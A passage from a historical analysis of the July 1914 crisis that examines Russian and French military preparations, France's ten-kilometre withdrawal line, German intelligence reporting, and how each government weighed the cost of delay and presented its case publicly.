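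The schedules support a middle position. Outside the training exercises, they did not provide for the general call-up of men and horses that mobilization requires. Units received their transport plans but could not open them. The Tsar's order of 29 July had to call up all the reservists in the four districts, and to take horses, carts and harness from the population, because the preparatory period had not done so. On that day, Russian reservists were still working in the mines of German Silesia. The army began to form its reserve divisions in the four districts only on 30 July.

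How much mobilization added also depended on the kind of unit. Russia kept its cavalry close to war strength in peacetime, and the German General Staff estimated that the twelve cavalry divisions on the western border could assemble within hours and ride into Germany or Austria-Hungary. Mobilization added little to a regiment like the 6th Hussars. Infantry regiments in the same area still needed large numbers of reservists. Their peacetime companies had numbered 158 men since 1909, up from 116, but the regiments could not fight a major battle until the reservists arrived.

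For most of the army, the measures reduced the time mobilization would take once it began. Neither the regulation nor the orders that followed from it give the number of days saved, although Germany's own timetable depended on that number.

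## France's covering force and the ten-kilometre line

France could assemble its army much faster than Russia could, but it would face most of the German army. French mobilization took seventeen days, from 2 to 18 August, and involved more than three million men, according to *1914 French mobilization*. For much of that time, the armies arriving by train in Lorraine would be incomplete and a few days' march from the German fortresses of Metz and Strasbourg. French planners therefore needed troops on the frontier who could fight in the first hours, before any reservists were ready.

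### The covering force and Plan XVII

These troops were the covering force, or *couverture*. Five army corps, the 2nd, 6th, 20th, 21st and 7th, supplied it and held the border from Belgium to Switzerland alongside several cavalry divisions. In 1913 France lengthened military service from two years to three, which let it keep about 200 men in each infantry company of the covering force, compared with about 140 in the interior.

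*The Memoirs of Marshal Foch* describes in detail how one of these corps spent the crisis. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded all the Allied armies on the Western Front, led the 20th Corps at Nancy, close to the border. His corps had to watch the Germans while the political tension lasted and, if the crisis grew worse, screen the lower Meurthe river so that the French Second Army could assemble behind it.

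France's Second Army was assembling to attack. The French war plan, Plan XVII, placed five armies along the frontier and stated that the commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, meant to attack the German armies with all his forces. Joffre later called it only a plan of concentration. Van Evera quotes him as having no preconceived idea beyond "a full determination to take the offensive with all my forces assembled". France had also promised Russia an early attack, so that Germany could not defeat the two allies one at a time.

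The covering force therefore protected preparations for an offensive even while it dug trenches. Joffre's secret instructions of 2 August told the 20th Corps to press on with its defences east of Nancy "so as to ensure the passage of the Meurthe". Those defences would stop a German raid and also keep the river crossings in French hands for an advance. On 14 August the Second Army, including the 20th Corps, attacked into German Lorraine. A German scout who watched Foch's men digging on 31 July would have been right to report both a defensive position and troops who would invade Germany two weeks later.

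The scout could still have learned something from the absence of long lines of troop trains from the interior. Such trains would have been much stronger evidence of a coming French attack than a few regiments on a hill near the border. The covering force could raid German territory but could not invade it alone. Two more corps began to reach Foch's part of the front on 8 August and another on the 12th, and the same instructions ruled out a general offensive until all the French forces had assembled. Until then Foch had to avoid starting a fight, even to gain information about the enemy.

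Foch doubted that an attack in Lorraine could achieve much. The only usable ground was a gap of about thirty miles, much of it covered by woods, ponds and canals. German troops could strike the attackers from Metz on one side and from the direction of Strasbourg on the other. He thought a small German force could stop an army there. Foch wrote this after the war, knowing that the offensive had failed. *The Battle of the Marne* (Perris, 1920) describes the French army of Lorraine as trapped at Sarrebourg and Morhange on 20 August.

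A French head start of a day or two threatened Germany's timetable, because the French army would be harder to destroy quickly if it had finished assembling before the Germans reached it. If Foch was right about the terrain, the head start put Germany in little danger of invasion.

### From recalled generals to frontier patrols

When the crisis became public, President Raymond Poincaré and René Viviani, who was both prime minister and foreign minister, were sailing home from a visit to Russia. They did not reach Paris until 29 July. Foch was also away, having left Nancy on 18 July for a two-week holiday in Brittany. The war minister, Adolphe Messimy, took the first steps without them.

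| Date | French step | Limit still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Messimy recalls generals from leave | Other soldiers stay on leave |
| 26 July | He stops further leave; Foch sets out for Nancy | No frontier deployment |
| 27 July | He recalls all officers and men on leave and starts security precautions that affect civilians | No frontier deployment |
| 28 July | Surveillance of the frontier begins | No covering positions |
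| 29 July | The 20th Corps starts field works east of Nancy | No covering positions |
| 30 July | Covering troops within marching distance move up | No trains, no reservists, nobody beyond the ten-kilometre line |
| 31 July | The rest of the covering force moves up | No reservists; the line stays |
| 1 August | The government orders general mobilization | The line stays, except against a definite attack |
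| 2 August | The government lifts the ten-kilometre restriction | Nobody may cross the frontier |

Over the first few days Messimy also brought units back from training camps to their garrisons and put guards on the railways. These measures resembled Russia's, but France introduced them more slowly. It took each step separately and usually waited a day before the next, whereas Russia had begun both of its schedules at once. The French government could therefore have stopped at almost any point without undoing much.

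The cabinet tried to keep all this quiet. According to Stefan Schmidt's *Die Phase der Verhandlungen* ("The phase of negotiations"), this was partly ordinary military secrecy and partly worry about the French public. The trade unions had repeatedly called for a general strike and an uprising if France mobilized. The prefects, who governed the departments, were instructed by telegram to watch the press and avoid any conspicuous measure that might alarm people. Poincaré, who was at sea, decided on 25 July not to hurry home because an early return would frighten the public and suggest that France might become involved.

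Because France was hiding these measures from its own trade unions, it could hardly reassure Germany about them. German agents could see soldiers returning to barracks, but the French government did not publicly explain why they were returning or which measures it had decided against.

### The cabinet of 30 July

The cabinet met on the morning of 30 July, the day after Poincaré and Viviani returned. Joffre wanted the whole covering force in its wartime positions, which meant moving some units by train and calling up reservists to bring units to full strength. Messimy presented the request, and the cabinet granted only part of it.

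Units that could reach their positions on foot were allowed to go, while those that needed trains had to stay where they were, ready to leave. The army could not call up reservists, and it had to buy horses instead of requisitioning them.

The ministers also drew a line from Hussigny, on the border with Luxembourg, to Delle, on the Swiss frontier. The order defined it by listing places along the way, and on average it lay ten kilometres, or about six miles, inside France. *Military Operations*, the British official history, records that no individual or patrol could cross the line under any pretext, and gives its purpose as preventing a frontier incident.

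On the evening of 30 July, Foch's covering troops left their barracks and marched towards Germany, and by the next morning more French soldiers were near the border than the day before. People usually call this the ten-kilometre withdrawal, which is misleading because France gave up ground only in the sense that the troops stopped short of the positions in its war plan. Someone who knew the plan could see this as a concession, but a German patrol would mainly have noticed French regiments arriving.

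Outsiders could probably check more easily whether France was keeping to the other restrictions. Calling up reservists takes men from workshops and farms, requisitioning takes horses from their owners in public, and troop trains displace ordinary traffic. The cabinet forbade all three, putting off the steps that would have looked most like mobilization to Germany and the French public.

The restrictions slowed some corps more than others, depending on where their troops were stationed. In the 20th Corps, Foch's plan allowed him to use about one division's worth of men for protection. He formed his forward line from regiments of both his infantry divisions and kept most of one division in Nancy so that the town would look normal. The other division left Toul on foot at five in the morning on 31 July and was in its quarters south of Nancy that afternoon. When the order to send forward the covering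 troops came later that day, both divisions were already in position, lacking only their reservists and some detailed instructions. The ban on trains had hardly delayed the corps at all, though it could delay units stationed further away by a day or more.

### Joffre's ten to twelve miles

Joffre thought the compromise was dangerous. On the afternoon of 31 July he gave Messimy a note for the cabinet, which he later printed in his memoirs. He wrote that from that evening, each day's delay in calling up reservists and sending out the full covering force would push the French armies' assembly areas back by fifteen to twenty kilometres, and that France would have to abandon that much territory at the outset. He added that as commander-in-chief he could not accept the responsibility.

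The figure looks like a day's march for infantry facing little resistance. For comparison, Perris says British regulars averaged twenty miles under a hot sun as they retreated on 25 August. Joffre seems to have reasoned that if the French started a day late, the Germans could march for a day before anyone was ready to stop them. French trains would then have to unload further back, out of German reach.

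When Joffre argued that a day's delay would put France a day behind, he assumed that Germany was already mobilizing in secret. If neither side had called up its reservists, France would not have fallen a day behind by waiting. Joffre also assumed that the French railways could not make up lost time, which was reasonable given how hard the timetables were to change.

The weakest assumption was that Germany would use its head start to attack the places where the French were assembling, because the main German attack was going through Belgium. When Foch sent troops forward to the river Seille on 6 August, they met only small detachments of cavalry and cyclists in most places, and infantry and artillery at two villages. Reports suggested that the Germans opposite him were still organizing after a hurried mobilization. France would probably not have lost ten miles of Lorraine through a day's delay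 on 31 July.

Joffre could not have known this. On 30 July Foch had reports that Metz was garrisoned and that troops were leaving trains to the north of it, and he thought a strong surprise attack was possible at any moment. On the night of 3 August another source, which he considered reliable, warned of an attack along the whole front, but none came. A careful general would plan for the worst after such warnings. But Joffre's estimate described what might happen if Germany attacked at once, and he presented it to ministers as what France would lose with each day of delay.

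The estimate also assumed that attackers could take ground quickly and keep it. Van Evera blames this belief for much of the pressure to mobilize first. If defenders with machine guns and trenches could hold off larger forces, a day's delay might mean a harder fight for a frontier regiment, but France would not lose a strip of territory ten miles deep. The French learned how strong the defence could be when they attacked at Morhange.

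In the terms of the earlier example, Joffre gave the ministers a value for *L*, the loss from waiting if the other side means to attack. He did not say how likely an attack was or what France might lose by moving too soon. Those questions were for the ministers to decide, but his note made them hard to raise, because a politician who asked for another day now seemed to be giving up French villages.

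Late on 31 July the cabinet let Joffre send out the whole covering force, including the units that needed trains, but it still refused to call up reservists and kept the ten-kilometre line. The next morning Joffre said that the mobilization order had to go out by four that afternoon if 2 August was to be the first day of mobilization. The ministers agreed, and the order reached Nancy at 3.55 p.m. The war minister then telegraphed again to say that troops must stay behind the line.

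### Whom the line was meant to persuade

France kept its troops back from the border mainly to influence Britain, which had made no binding promise to fight for France and whose government was divided. On 30 July Viviani telegraphed Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, with information for Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. He explained that France's war plan had an offensive spirit and put the covering troops as close to the border as possible. By leaving a strip of its territory undefended, France wanted to show that neither it nor Russia would be responsible for an attack. This argument could work only if the British understood that France was holding back from an offensive plan.

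Poincaré followed this up with a letter to King George V on 31 July. He described Germany's preparations near the French frontier and argued that peace would be more likely if Britain, France and Russia appeared united. The ten-kilometre line strengthened his case, since Britain would find it easier to support a country that was visibly avoiding a fight.

French public opinion mattered almost as much. Poincaré wrote in his diary in January 1915 that he had always believed the French would not want to declare war for Serbia. He thought they might even have been divided over keeping their promises to Russia, but he had never doubted that they would fight if attacked. The acting foreign minister, Jean-Baptiste Bienvenu-Martin, had told the British ambassador much the same on 25 July 1914.

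France publicized its restraint to this audience. The historian Jules Isaac later recalled that in 1914 people knew almost nothing about French military measures except the ten-kilometre withdrawal. A reader of French newspapers could therefore have known that the army was standing back from the border without knowing about the six days of preparations before it.

Schmidt sees the same approach in French diplomacy from the start of the crisis. On 24 July Philippe Berthelot, a senior foreign ministry official, advised Serbia to accept whatever it could without giving up its sovereignty. If Austria-Hungary still refused to negotiate, it would be admitting that it wanted a war. The next day Poincaré supported asking for more time for Serbia. He expected Germany not to help, but noted that a refusal would put it in a very false position. Schmidt calls this a double strategy because French leaders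 would accept a peaceful settlement on some terms while also trying to enter any war on the best possible footing.

The historian John Keiger is more sympathetic to French leaders, arguing that they mostly reacted to events and worried above all about keeping Britain's support and national unity. The ten-kilometre line is consistent with both accounts, because a French government would have wanted to avoid a border clash whether it hoped for peace or expected war and needed the Germans to fire first. Viviani and Poincaré may have supported the order for different reasons. They had already argued on 27 July over a British mediation proposal that Viviani was willing to consider and Poincaré thought would give Austria-Hungary a free hand in Serbia.

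Germany was the third audience, and the line had some value for it. With French patrols well back from the border, a nervous lieutenant was less likely to start the war by accident. The line also made a sudden raid by the covering force harder, since the troops would first have to cross several miles of French territory.

But the line gave Germany very little evidence about what France would do two weeks later. By Montgomery's standard, a concession is convincing if a state that wanted to attack would refuse to make it. France planned to attack if war came, and its generals could accept the line because their offensive would not start until the army had assembled. Keeping the covering force six miles back for three days did not delay the Second Army's advance on 14 August, so a France that had wanted war from the beginning could have given the same order.

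The line put a country that really feared attack at the greatest disadvantage, because it left good defensive ground empty. Near Nancy it put Mont d'Amance, Mont St. Jean and the heights of La Rochette out of bounds. Foch considered these hills the keys to the town and thought the Germans could easily seize them if they were undefended. On 31 July he ordered his divisions to push their forward units beyond the line and occupy them. He obtained permission only the next day.

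The rule that no individual could cross the line had an exception at one of the most sensitive points on the frontier. Foch had a good defensive reason, but a German observer could not have known it. If Germany had known exactly where the line ran, it might have concluded that the French government was lying or did not control its generals. A demilitarized strip is more convincing when it is drawn from the start to exclude the hills that a local commander will refuse to leave.

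By Joffre's own figures, the restriction was a modest military disadvantage. Ten kilometres is between half and two-thirds of what he said France would lose for each day's delay, and the government lifted the restriction on 2 August after reports that German patrols had crossed the border. Joffre passed on the news by telephone at 5.30 that afternoon, but still told his commanders to stay out of Germany, because for moral and diplomatic reasons "the entire responsibility for hostilities should be left to the Germans". The next morning he repeated that nobody must cross the frontier, though Foch's troops got permission to scout a mile ahead of their positions.

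It is hard to tell whether the line changed anyone's mind. Britain entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium, and Foch himself says that this and the invasion of Luxembourg removed London's last hesitations. The French public did unite, but Germany's declaration of war on France would have done much to unite it anyway. The line probably helped the case against Germany mainly by keeping a French mistake from spoiling it.

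### The advice to Russia

While France was trying to look restrained in the west, it also had to decide what to tell Russia, an ally it had already refused to hold back. On 26 and 27 July the German ambassador in Paris, Wilhelm von Schoen, asked the French to urge moderation in St Petersburg. Bienvenu-Martin turned him down, and Viviani approved the refusal by telegram from his ship on the 28th. Sazonov had made clear that he would reject any such pressure.

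France accepted a British proposal of 26 July for a conference of ambassadors in London. Under the proposal, Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia would suspend "all active military operations" during the talks, but it did not mention mobilization. Schmidt points out that these terms suited France, because Austria-Hungary would have to refrain from invading Serbia while Russia could mobilize during the talks and put Germany under great pressure to settle.

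During the night of 29 to 30 July, Paris learned that Germany had threatened to mobilize unless Russia stopped its military preparations. Sazonov said that Russia could not agree, would speed up its armament, and had to treat war as probably unavoidable. Viviani and Messimy took the message to Poincaré before dawn.

In his official reply on the morning of the 30th, Viviani promised that France would meet all its obligations as an ally. He also asked that Russia, while taking the precautions it thought necessary, do nothing immediately that might give Germany a pretext for total or partial mobilization. On its own, this was sensible advice from a government that wanted more time for diplomacy.

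Messimy was more candid with the Russian military attaché, Count Alexei Ignatiev. According to a telegram from the Russian ambassador, Alexander Izvolsky, Messimy suggested that Russia could declare itself willing, in the higher interests of peace, to slow its mobilization for a while. He added that Russia could still continue its preparations, or even step them up, as long as it avoided moving large numbers of troops by rail. A senior French diplomat, Pierre de Margerie, likewise told Izvolsky that France did not want to interfere with the preparations but would like them to be less open and provocative.

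Messimy's advice is the best French evidence for Trachtenberg's charge of duplicity, which Jervis and colleagues discuss, because he was proposing that Russia give a false reassurance. The advice also resembles the limits the French cabinet set for its own army a few hours later. In both cases the army would avoid conspicuous train movements while quieter work went on. The main difference is that France did hold its troops back and leave some ground open, whereas Messimy was asking Russia to announce a slowdown that would not happen.

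More charitably, Messimy may have wanted to deny Germany an excuse to mobilize, so that Grey's mediation had another day or two to work, without leaving Russia unprepared if it failed. Avoiding mass rail transport would also have limited Russia's preparations, since Russia could not have assembled its main armies without it. France had good reasons to want both peace and a ready ally, but the plan could only work if the Germans believed the announcement and failed to notice the continuing preparations, and they were already receiving reports of them from inside Russia.

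The advice had no chance to work, because the Tsar approved general mobilization that same afternoon. Izvolsky's telegram reporting it became public only after the Russian Revolution, when the Soviet government opened the old regime's diplomatic files. Even without seeing the telegram, German leaders in 1914 had reason to doubt what Russia told them after Yanushkevich's assurance of the day before.

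## What Germany saw and how it read it

Germany could check a Russian general's account of his army's activities through Section IIIb, the General Staff's secret military intelligence service. On 25 July, two days after the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum, the section's chief, Major Walter Nicolai, sent instructions to his officers on the borders. Over the next six days Berlin learned a good deal about Russian preparations and rather less about French ones, but it had very little direct evidence of what either government meant to do with them.

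### Nicolai's service

The main study of the service during the crisis is Trumpener's *War Premeditated?* (1976). Trumpener worked largely from a typescript history by Gempp, who ran the intelligence post at Königsberg in 1914 and later became Nicolai's deputy. Some intelligence offices had destroyed their records in 1918 and 1919, so Gempp filled the gaps from other officers' memories and private papers. Trumpener compared the typescript with surviving documents and found it generally very reliable.

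Nicolai had intelligence officers at army corps headquarters along the borders. The army's rank list printed their names separately, usually with a note that they were on special posting to the General Staff, so a foreign reader could easily pick them out. The officers' areas followed corps boundaries, so the officer at Karlsruhe covered the French fortress of Belfort, although his colleague in Strasbourg was much closer.

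In Berlin, Section IIIb had one desk for Russia and another for France, while the navy handled espionage in Britain. According to 1914-1918-online, the French desk tended to persuade the General Staff that France was not a very formidable opponent. Gunther Frantz handled Russia before the war, and his later study of the Russian mobilization is fairly charitable to the Russian General Staff. His view deserves some weight because his job had been to find out what that staff was planning against Germany.

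The service had several sources. Major Bernhard von Eggeling, the military attaché in St Petersburg, could talk to Russian generals, and the Kaiser also had a personal military representative at the Tsar's court. Consuls reported from provincial towns, frontier posts watched the other side of the border, and wireless operators listened for unusual traffic. A few agents lived in Russia.

Nicolai also used "tension travellers", people he sent across the border during a crisis to look for signs of mobilization. He had done this once before, in March 1914, when relations with Russia were strained. One traveller, Henoumont, had been to Warsaw and back twice by 30 July. Another, Stratton, an executive of the Pyrene Company in London, later made a second trip to Russia for the Germans, but his handler reported that he would not work against Britain.

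A traveller on a train could count troop transports but could not see the office work that made up much of Russia's first schedule. Even the attaché, who could ask what the measures were for, depended on Russian officers for the answer.

On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess incoming reports. It consisted of the staff of one department, with one officer each from three others and from Section IIIb. The board produced a summary each afternoon from 27 to 30 July. The first is marked "top secret" and as written by an officer, presumably to keep it from the clerks. Only the summary of 29 July appeared in print soon after the war. Trumpener used copies of all four from the files of Württemberg's war ministers, so he could follow the board's view from day to day.

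### What reached Berlin, and when

Van Evera, relying heavily on Trumpener, worked out how long the main secret steps stayed hidden. The table combines Van Evera's times with the German government's account of the first French report and of the partial mobilization.

| Measure | Orders went out | First sign in Berlin | Berlin was sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Period Preparatory to War | Between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on 26 July | Early on 26 July | 4 p.m. on 27 July |
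| French premobilization measures | From 25 July, with additions on 26 and 27 July | 27 July, a single report | Not yet on 28 July |
| Russian partial mobilization | About midnight on 29 July | 29 July, from the Russian government | 29 July |
| Russian general mobilization | About 6 p.m. on 30 July | Rumours very late on 30 July | 11.45 a.m. on 31 July |

Van Evera concludes that governments noticed signs of most major secret steps within six to eighteen hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. A state could therefore gain at most two to four days by starting first. The six-to-eighteen-hour estimate fits the Russian measures but not the French ones, which by his own account Germany seems to have discovered about two days late.

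The quieter steps gave a state its head start, and they also took longer to confirm. Sazonov apparently thought that Russia could keep even a general mobilization secret for a while, but on the morning of 31 July the German ambassador amazed officials at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red mobilization posters. A state had to announce a general mobilization in order to call up millions of reservists. The preparatory measures needed no such announcement, and the board took a day and a half to two days to be certain that they had begun.

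The board was right on 27 July that the Russian preparations had begun, but it wrongly believed that Russia had already ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa. Trumpener traces this mistake mainly to a report that Eggeling sent on 26 July. He does not blame Eggeling, because the French military attaché had made the same mistake and reported it to Paris. If an allied officer in St Petersburg could not tell the preparatory measures from mobilization, a German officer had little chance of doing so.

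The false report exaggerated how far Russia had gone, since neither the Kiev nor the Odessa district had orders to mobilize yet. But it also understated how widely Russia was preparing. Kiev and Odessa faced Austria-Hungary and Romania, while the real preparations covered all of European Russia, including the two districts on the German border.

Germany's first report about France, on 27 July, was that the French 14th Corps had broken off its manoeuvres and returned to its garrison, according to the German White Book. The Foreign Office in Berlin published the White Book in August 1914 as the official case for war, and *Why We Are at War* (Barker, Davis and colleagues, 1914) reprinted its English version without correcting the language. The 14th Corps was not one of the five corps of the covering force, which guarded France's frontier with Germany.

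The French covering troops had not moved by then, so a frontier post had little to see. France had also introduced its measures gradually and quietly. A German officer who expected little of the French army may have been slower to look for these measures.

German intelligence reports around 28 July used the word *Grenzschutz*, or frontier protection. Trumpener explains that it meant much the same as the French *couverture*. German officers therefore recognized a covering force and had a word for it that did not imply the main army would attack.

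By 30 July, Berlin had received reports of Russian preparations against both Austria-Hungary and Germany. Henoumont had seen "numerous troop transports from Kiev toward the Austrian border", and an agent in Ukraine cabled that the Russian 9th Infantry Division had left Poltava for Kiev. Both movements fitted Russia's claim that it was acting against Austria-Hungary. But the board's 30 July summary listed reports of martial law in Kovno, Grodno, Riga, Libau, Bialystok and Vilna, which lay opposite East Prussia or near the Baltic. Martial law helps both to protect a fortress from spies and to clear the way for an advance, so these reports did not show whether Russia intended to defend itself or attack.

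The German commanders nearest the border had fewer doubts about where Russia's preparations were leading. General Hermann von François, who commanded a corps in East Prussia, took a long ride along the frontier. He then telegraphed his wife, who was on holiday, on the morning of 30 July to warn her in their private code that the "music" was about to start. Russia ordered general mobilization that evening. The news did not surprise François or the two neighbouring corps commanders, but officers in Berlin were at first somewhat sceptical of it.

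### Bethmann's two warnings

According to the White Book, the first news of Russian "mobilization" reached Berlin on the evening of 26 July. Bethmann had the German ambassadors in London, Paris and St Petersburg point out the danger. He warned the Russian government that "preparatory military measures" would force Germany to mobilize its army. "But mobilization means war", he added, and because of France's obligations to Russia, Germany would have to mobilize against both countries. He also argued that Russia could wait, because Austria-Hungary would leave Serbia in existence and there would be time to reach an understanding later.

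Germany's warning set a very low threshold for war. Read literally, it barred Russia from even preparing to mobilize, which Russia was already doing under the Period Preparatory to War. But Germany did not mobilize until 1 August, so a Russian minister could reasonably have concluded that it was bluffing, or that it would tolerate preparations as long as Russia did not call them mobilization. The Russian generals relied on that distinction whenever they spoke to Eggeling.

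In the conversation in which he gave his word of honour, Sukhomlinov also told Eggeling that if Austria-Hungary crossed the Serbian border, Russia would mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts, but under no circumstances those facing Germany. When Eggeling asked what a mobilization against Austria-Hungary was meant to achieve, Sukhomlinov shrugged and referred him to the diplomats. The White Book dates this conversation to 27 July, and the German General Staff's book dates it to 26 July.

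Sukhomlinov was describing a threat meant to coerce Austria-Hungary, which could avoid it by staying out of Serbia. Eggeling answered that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone would be extremely menacing for Germany too. He had a point, because Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary and so was bound to be involved.

Bethmann warned Russia again on 29 July. Van Evera describes this as an open warning that Germany would mobilize if Russia mobilized even partially. The version that reached Paris that night was broader. Sazonov took it as a demand that Russia stop all its military preparations, and refused. Russia might have postponed a partial mobilization while keeping its troops in their garrisons, ready to start. Stopping all its preparations would have meant giving up the time it had gained since the 26th, while Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia.

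Trachtenberg, writing in Jervis and colleagues, argues that the Italian historian Luigi Albertini underestimated how much the Russian preparations worried Germany, and so made German policy, including both warnings, look more aggressive and less reactive. Trumpener's evidence supports Trachtenberg, since the first warning came hours after the first reports. But Germany was also using the warnings to try to keep Russia out of Austria-Hungary's war against Serbia, even if Bethmann's alarm at the Russian preparations was sincere.

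Russian officials made the alarm worse by denying what German agents could see. On 29 July Sazonov assured Pourtalès that Russia was taking "no steps" against Germany, which was untrue. Pourtalès told him that exchanging ideas would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, after the "baneful step of mobilization."

### How many days Germany could spare

Moltke gave Bethmann the military view in a memorandum, translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914). The translation is dated 29 July, but Trachtenberg dates the memorandum to the 28th. The memorandum no longer repeats the false report about Kiev and Odessa. Moltke wrote that Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve army corps in the Kiev, Odessa and Moscow districts, compared with the eight that Austria-Hungary had mobilized to fight Serbia. Russia had ordered similar preparations opposite the German border and on the Baltic.

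He then described how this would lead to a European war. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would face Russia as well, so it would have to mobilize the other half of its army. Austria-Hungary and Russia would inevitably clash, and Germany would have to mobilize to help its ally. Russia would mobilize its remaining districts, claim that Germany was attacking it, and obtain France's support. "The mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe" could then begin.

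Moltke thought Russia was deliberately forcing Austria-Hungary and Germany to mobilize openly first. By insisting that it was only preparing "just in case", he believed, Russia could get ready to advance within a few days of announcing its own mobilization. In his account, the Russian measures were both coercion and a head start for an attack. But that account begins with Austria-Hungary marching into Serbia, which he treated as a private punishment that should not concern anyone else. Russia had told Germany that it would mobilize if this happened. The same facts fit a Russia that was trying to stop the march and preparing in case it couldn't.

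He was more tentative about France, which he wrote "also appears to be taking preparatory measures for a possible mobilization". He concluded from this that Russia and France were clearly acting jointly. The inference was weak, because two allies who feared the same war would both have started preparing within a day or so of the ultimatum, whether or not they had coordinated. Germany had also seen very little of the French measures when he wrote.

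In the memorandum, Moltke asked Bethmann to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk a war, because the military situation was becoming less favourable by the day. He did not explicitly request mobilization. His argument about timing did not depend on Russian motives. In the terms of the earlier example, he was arguing that Germany's loss from waiting, *L*, grew each day that Russia prepared, even if the chance of an attack stayed the same.

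Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed less worried about a short delay. Van Evera quotes him as thinking it acceptable for German mobilization to follow "two or three days later than the Russian and Austrian", since Germany would still finish first.

The Russian General Staff's prewar estimates offer a rough check. The staff thought Russia would need thirteen to fifteen days to mobilize and Germany twelve in the east. If Germany began two or three days after Russia, it would be ready on about the fourteenth or fifteenth day of Russia's mobilization, at about the same time as Russia. If Falkenhayn was thinking of the whole Russian army, Germany had a much larger margin, since the troops from Turkestan and the Caucasus needed forty days.

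The margin also depended on how much time Russia's preparations had already saved. If, for example, they had saved two days, Russia would need eleven to thirteen days, and Germany would finish last if it started two days later. Nobody in Berlin knew how many days the Russian measures had saved, so Falkenhayn and Moltke could have agreed about the railways and still disagreed about the danger.

Moltke had another reason to hurry. Before the war he had written that Germany could not advance through Belgium without Liège, and could take it only by attacking at once, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. Falkenhayn's comparison with Russia did not account for this, since Germany could finish mobilizing first and still reach Liège too late. The warnings to Russia also made a surprise attack in the west harder. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz complained afterwards that on 29 July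 German diplomats had given Belgium and Britain several days' notice of the attack.

Both men changed position during the crisis. Falkenhayn favoured moving first at other points, and on 1 August his ministry was reportedly "very indignant" that Germany had lost a day by not mobilizing on 30 July. Moltke had feared a European war and told Bethmann it would ruin civilization for decades. But by 30 July he was urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize because every hour of delay gave Russia a head start.

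By 1 August, Bethmann had also come to measure delay in lost territory. He told one of his ambassadors that if Germany fell behind, it would leave East Prussia, West Prussia and perhaps also Posen and Silesia "at the mercy of the Russians". Like Joffre's figure of ten to twelve miles a day, this was what a country could lose if its enemy attacked at once and succeeded.

Trumpener concludes that German army leaders had considerably more and better information about the Russian preparations than the published diplomatic documents suggest. He writes that this makes the generals' demands for countermeasures "perhaps a bit more understandable". His evidence shows that they were responding to real Russian measures, but not that they judged the danger correctly, since the reports they received contained no estimate of how far Russia could get by attacking early.

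### The proclamation of 31 July

The first fairly definite news of Russian general mobilization reached Berlin at about seven on the morning of 31 July. The German government waited for better evidence, which came at 11.45. At about one o'clock it proclaimed imminent danger of war, nineteen hours after Russia had issued its order. The government gave Russia twelve hours to stop its military measures against both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral.

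Germany had waited longer than Bethmann's first warning implied it would. One political reason, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, is that governments gave up some of the advantage of a sudden strike in order to justify a defensive war. The Russian order helped German leaders unite public opinion, particularly by winning over the socialists. Falkenhayn's two or three days were therefore useful to Bethmann, even if Moltke was right about the military disadvantage.

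The Kaiser telegraphed the Tsar at 2 p.m., after the proclamation. He complained of "serious preparations for war" on his eastern frontier and wrote that Russia could still save the peace by stopping them. He did not mention general mobilization, although his own government had just responded to it. Someone who read only this telegram could have thought he was reacting to the preparatory measures alone.

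The Tsar had written that day that it was technically impossible to stop his preparations, but that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued. On 1 August he said he understood why Germany had to mobilize and asked Wilhelm for the same promise, that mobilization would not mean war. Wilhelm could not truthfully give it, because German troops would have to seize Liège within days. He asked instead for an immediate answer to his ultimatum and for Russian troops to stay off German soil.

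### The public case

The White Book was headed "How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence and thereby made the European War". The table compares the book's descriptions of enemy preparations with what officials had said to one another during the crisis.

| Date | Speaker or text | Whose measures | Words | How it treated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Sukhomlinov, to Eggeling | Russian | "merely preparations" | Precaution |
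| 26 July | Bethmann, to Russia | Russian | "preparatory military measures" | Purpose left open, but a reason for Germany to mobilize |
| 26 July | Eggeling, to Sukhomlinov | Russian | "extremely menacing also for Germany" | Coercion of Austria-Hungary that endangered Germany too |
| 28 or 29 July | Moltke, to Bethmann | Russian | "comprehensive preparations for war" | Coercion, and a head start for an attack |
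| 28 or 29 July | Moltke, to Bethmann | French | "preparatory measures for a possible mobilization" | Purpose left open |
| 31 July | The Kaiser, to the Tsar | Russian | "serious preparations for war" | Preparation for attack |
| August | White Book | Russian | "obviously directed against us" | Preparation for attack |
| August | White Book | French | "rapidly progressing military preparations" | Part of the threat to Germany |

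Moltke had distinguished between preparing to mobilize and mobilizing, but the White Book mostly did not. It described "Russian mobilization" from 26 July onwards, three days before Russia ordered any. It repeated the false report about Kiev and Odessa, or at least used its language. A reader would have thought that Russia had been mobilizing for almost a week before Germany reacted, which made the German response seem very patient.

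They also dated the Russian general mobilization to the afternoon of 31 July, although the order had gone out on the evening of the 30th. The later date does not fit their own account, in which Germany learned of the mobilization and responded that same afternoon, because Germany's proclamation came at about one o'clock. The error made the Tsar look worse, since he seemed to have promised peace at two in the afternoon, at about the moment he was ordering his whole army to mobilize. It did not make Germany look more patient, because the true date put Russia's order almost a day further ahead of Germany's response.

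The White Book's charge that Russia deceived Germany is better supported. The book prints Eggeling's report of his conversation with Yanushkevich on 29 July, and Dobrorolsky's later account suggests that Eggeling was right to distrust what he heard. But the White Book goes too far in claiming that Russia denied "all such measures" on its word of honour. Sukhomlinov had admitted to making preparations, and the White Book itself records that Russia announced the partial mobilization on the 29th.

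German writers also used Yanushkevich's word of honour as evidence that Russia knew of no German military measures. In *The genesis of the great war*, Helfferich asked whether Yanushkevich would have assured Eggeling on 29 July that Russia was mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary if Russia had really known of such measures. The argument works only if Yanushkevich was being candid, but the White Book presents the same conversation as an attempt to mislead. If he was hiding a plan for general mobilization, his assurance is not evidence of what he thought Germany was doing.

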